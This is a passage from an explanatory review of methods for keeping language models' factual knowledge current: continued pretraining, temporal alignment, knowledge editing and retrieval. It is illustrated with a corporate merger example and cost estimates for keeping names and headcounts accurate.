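| Differences mixed with old text | 6 | 275 | 338 | 323 | 314 |
| Differences, training only added weights | 2 | 297 | 340 | 375 | 334 |

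In the first update, training on the differences lowered perplexity on changed facts by 22%, while training on the full copy, most of which the model had already seen, lowered it by 1%. But training on the differences also made the model assign lower probability to unchanged facts. This is catastrophic forgetting, which happens because training on new text alters weights that older facts also depend on. Compared with the model that had no updates, perplexity on unchanged facts was 6%, 15%, 33% and then 10% higher after successive updates, although Jang and colleagues describe the forgetting as growing with every update.

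Mixing in old text (replay) and training only a set of added weights both reduced the forgetting. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that most remedies still rely on replay or on restricting which weights can change.

The perplexities are high because the test sentences simply joined a subject, a relation and an object. Perplexities also don't translate into a percentage of correct answers. The method ignores deletions, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. If a company removes an abolished department from its page, the file of differences contains no sentence about it, so the model gets no information that the department has gone.

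### Ten years of monthly updates

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a much longer test with 114 web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion weights on the first crawl, then updated them with each later one. For comparison, they trained new models from scratch at points about two years apart in the data.

The most balanced method devoted half of each update to the new month and half to all earlier months, and made smaller adjustments to the weights over the years. It used 440 billion tokens, while the seven models trained from scratch used 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as many. The updated model predicted text from past months about as well as those models did, and text from the current month about 2% better, because its training data was never two years out of date. When updates left out the earlier months, the model did best on the current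 month, but its perplexity on older months was about 8% higher than that of a model trained on every crawl.

Replay improved results on the documentation of NumPy, a programming library from 1995, lowering perplexity by about 3%, but it raised perplexity by about 3% on the documentation of PyTorch, which dates from 2016 and changes faster. A fast-growing company is probably more like PyTorch, since most of the older text about it describes a much smaller organisation. A developer who uses one mixture of old and new text for all subjects will therefore get worse results on some of them. Li and colleagues measured these effects only by perplexity, because accuracy tests at this scale were too noisy.

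In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on educational web pages crawled after the models' cutoffs, then measured how accurately they answered questions drawn from daily news. A carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens worked as well as a broader one of 40 billion, and most of the gain came in the first third of the training. All the training ran on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Average scores on thirteen tests of general ability changed by at most 0.01 (out of 1).

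Five of the six models improved on events after their original cutoff. How much of that is new knowledge is harder to tell. The published results give these average changes in accuracy across the six models, in percentage points:

| Type of question | Events before the original cutoff | Events after it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | +0.5 | +4.1 |
| True or false | +5.4 | +4.6 |

The multiple-choice gains seem to reflect new knowledge, because they are almost entirely on questions about recent events. On true-or-false questions, the models improved slightly more on old events than on recent ones. Öncel and colleagues attribute gains on old events mainly to older pages that reappear in newer crawls, but the models may also have become better at answering true-or-false questions.

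The researchers also wrote questions from pages published after all the new training text. The average gain in F1 (out of 1) on these questions was 0.028, compared with 0.043 on the main set of recent questions. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorised articles. It also suggests that much of the improvement comes from something other than knowledge of the particular event, although recent background can make an answer easier to guess.

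The models with the most original training for their size generally gained least, and Llama-3.2-1B got slightly worse. This pattern is tentative because only six models were tested. If it holds, it would matter for commercial assistants, which developers train heavily.

### Training a model to answer as of a year

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, asked whether a model could make better use of the recent facts it already had, without adding new ones through continued pretraining. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and 185 of a sample of 200 passed a manual check.

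Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but when a question gave no date, its answers matched 2019 best. The researchers tried three ways to correct this temporal default. First, they put the year and five example questions in the prompt. Second, they trained the model on 5,000 questions with the answers for 2022. Third, in an adaptive version of this training, they trained it to give the most recent answer it appeared to know for each question and to state the year. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

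| Method | Match with the 2022 answer | Match with the best-fitting answer from any year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Year and examples in the prompt | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Training on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive training | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Training the model on 2022 answers raised its score for that year by 62%, while its score for matching an answer from any year barely changed. The model was replacing old answers with newer ones on questions it already knew something about. It could not have learned the test answers during this training, because the training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages. Practice with the question format does not explain the shift towards recent answers either, because training on answers from randomly chosen years did not produce it.

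The same training could also align the model to an earlier year, raising its score for 2010 to up to 2.8 times the original. Of the years the researchers tried, alignment worked best for 2019. They suspect that the training data contained too little text about the latest years.

Temporal alignment teaches a general preference for later answers, so it can't supply a name missing from the training data. If a model's data ended in March 2026, training it to answer as of September would leave it still naming Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, or encourage it to invent a successor. Zhao and colleagues warn about this risk and chose training questions that the model could already partly answer.

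The prompt worked almost as well as training, so a user who states the year can get much of the benefit without changing the weights. Training is mainly useful for the many questions that don't mention a date.

### Changing facts one at a time

Knowledge editing aims to replace one answer and leave the rest of the model alone. ROME, a well-known method, treats a matrix of weights W in one layer as a lookup table. The activations for the subject, such as a company's name, serve as the key k, and the layer's output serves as the value. The program finds a value v that makes the new answer probable, then changes W as little as possible so that

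W × k = v

MEMIT extends the idea to many facts and several layers.

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested methods for editing a model's knowledge on five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using 506,035 questions drawn from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. In the detailed results for Llama 2, the accuracy of ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE, which stores changed weights separately and was designed for long sequences of edits, fell back to the model's original accuracy within 10,000 edits.

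A few hundred edits would cover few of the changes in a company. If the company moves 50 teams and changes the manager, reporting line, budget holder, name and division of each, the model needs 250 edits.

Ordinary training on the new questions and answers did better than the specialised editing methods. Thede and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. This worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, then performance deteriorated. Blending the new matrices with the earlier ones after each batch kept accuracy steady through all eight batches.

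Retrieval did better than every method that changed the model's weights, though it took up to twice as long to answer. It answered nearly all the original questions correctly and 79% of the reworded ones. The test favoured retrieval because the searchable memory held the questions themselves with their answers, whereas a company wiki is rarely so well organised.

Learning to repeat a fact is also easier than learning to use it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled. When the training repeated one statement in two formats, the models often recited the fact in reply to questions that required applying it. Counting these replies as correct raised their scores by 26–28 points. With 24 varied examples per fact, the increase was only 3–4 points.

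The researchers then taught the 4-billion-weight model twenty facts in sequence. Afterwards, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen after training on repeated statements, and 46% after training on varied examples. In a further test, how well the model retained an earlier fact depended on how they taught the later ones, while how they had taught the earlier fact made no clear difference. Most of these facts contradicted common knowledge, so a model may find a new reporting line easier to retain. The original model scored 91% when the prompt included the fact, but this was under the more lenient marking.

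Of these experiments, this one most resembles giving advice. An assistant could correctly state that procurement now approves supplier contracts and still send the new hire to the vice-president for approval.

### One merger, many facts

Suppose a firm has a purchasing department led by Ruiz and a contracts department led by Berg. It merges them into Supplier Services under Ruiz, who now reports to the chief financial officer. Someone edits the firm's model so that it names Ruiz as head of the contract reviewers. If the edit does not spread, the model holds these beliefs:

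| Fact | Before the merger | After the merger | Model after one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the contract reviewers | Berg | Ruiz | Ruiz |
| Their department | Contracts | Supplier Services | Contracts |
| Holder of the contracts budget | Berg | Ruiz | Berg |
| Ruiz's manager | Vice-president of operations | Chief financial officer | Vice-president of operations |

The edit replaced the model's description of a structure that had once existed with a description of one that never did. Its answers might now direct the new hire to Ruiz for approval and to Berg for the money.

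An edit also has to leave some facts unchanged. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a new American president, which changes who the first lady is but not the capital or the currency. In the firm, the merger changes the budget holder but not the address of the head office.

RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that depend on it and leaves other facts unchanged. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of editing a model to name a different sibling for the musician Prince. When asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, the model should then give the new sibling's profession, but it should still name the same mother for Prince. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for three editing methods on 100 single edits.

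| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact, with another name for the subject | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Logical consequences | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Facts about the new person | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | 22% | 60% | 50% |

The two newer methods reliably changed the fact itself, but the model still got about three quarters of its logical consequences wrong. A further test identified the edited person indirectly, through another fact (the sibling of the founder of Prince's record label), and all three methods scored exactly zero. A result this uniform could be partly due to a problem with the test. Some of the other scores may be too high, because *PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9% of the answers about implied facts in its test set appear word for word in the edit, where a model can copy them.

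One way to keep related facts consistent is to work out what other edits a change implies before making it. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit changes Alice's father to Carol but leaves her mother unchanged. The program applies the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse, queries the model for Carol's spouse, and adds the answer as a second edit.

A similar rule for companies would be that an employee's second-level manager is their manager's manager. But after the merger, the program would query the model for Ruiz's manager and get an outdated answer, the vice-president of operations. The rule would apply that error to every contract reviewer. No rule could produce the name "Supplier Services" or the size of the new budget either. Somebody has to supply the full list of changes, and a firm that has that list could put it in the prompt.

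### Which facts retraining can keep up with

| Method | Cost and speed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Hours a month for a small model in the test by Jang and colleagues, far more for a large one | Mostly facts that appear in plenty of text |
| Temporal alignment | One round of training on 5,000 questions in the work of Zhao and colleagues | Facts the model has already learned |
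| Knowledge editing | Quick for one fact, but the local methods that Thede and colleagues tested collapsed after a few hundred | The edited fact and some of its consequences |
| Supplying documents | No training, but a longer wait for each answer | Anything in writing, including private facts, if the search finds it |

Suppose a developer updates a model every three months and needs one month to prepare each update. Even if the model learns everything perfectly, its knowledge is between one and four months old. At four months, its headcount figure for a firm that grows by 10% a year is about 3% too low, and the number of layers implied by that figure has a 1.5% chance of being wrong. Retraining can easily keep pace with both if the firm is well known enough for the figures to appear in the training text. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the headcount figure would be 28% too low.

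Names are poorly suited to being stored in a model's weights, even at ordinary firms. With a mean tenure of 24 months, each name has a 15% chance of being out of date after four months, and a list of ten has an 81% chance of containing at least one error if people leave independently. A staff directory avoids the delay and can also restrict who sees an entry. Restricting access is much harder once a private fact is in weights that every employee's assistant shares.

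In principle, norms are the kind of knowledge best suited to retraining, because they change slowly and retrieval helps less with them. None of these experiments tested whether a model trained on recent writing about management gives different advice. Luu and colleagues' results suggest that training on recent text alone might change little, and that someone would have to write example questions with answers that are sound today.
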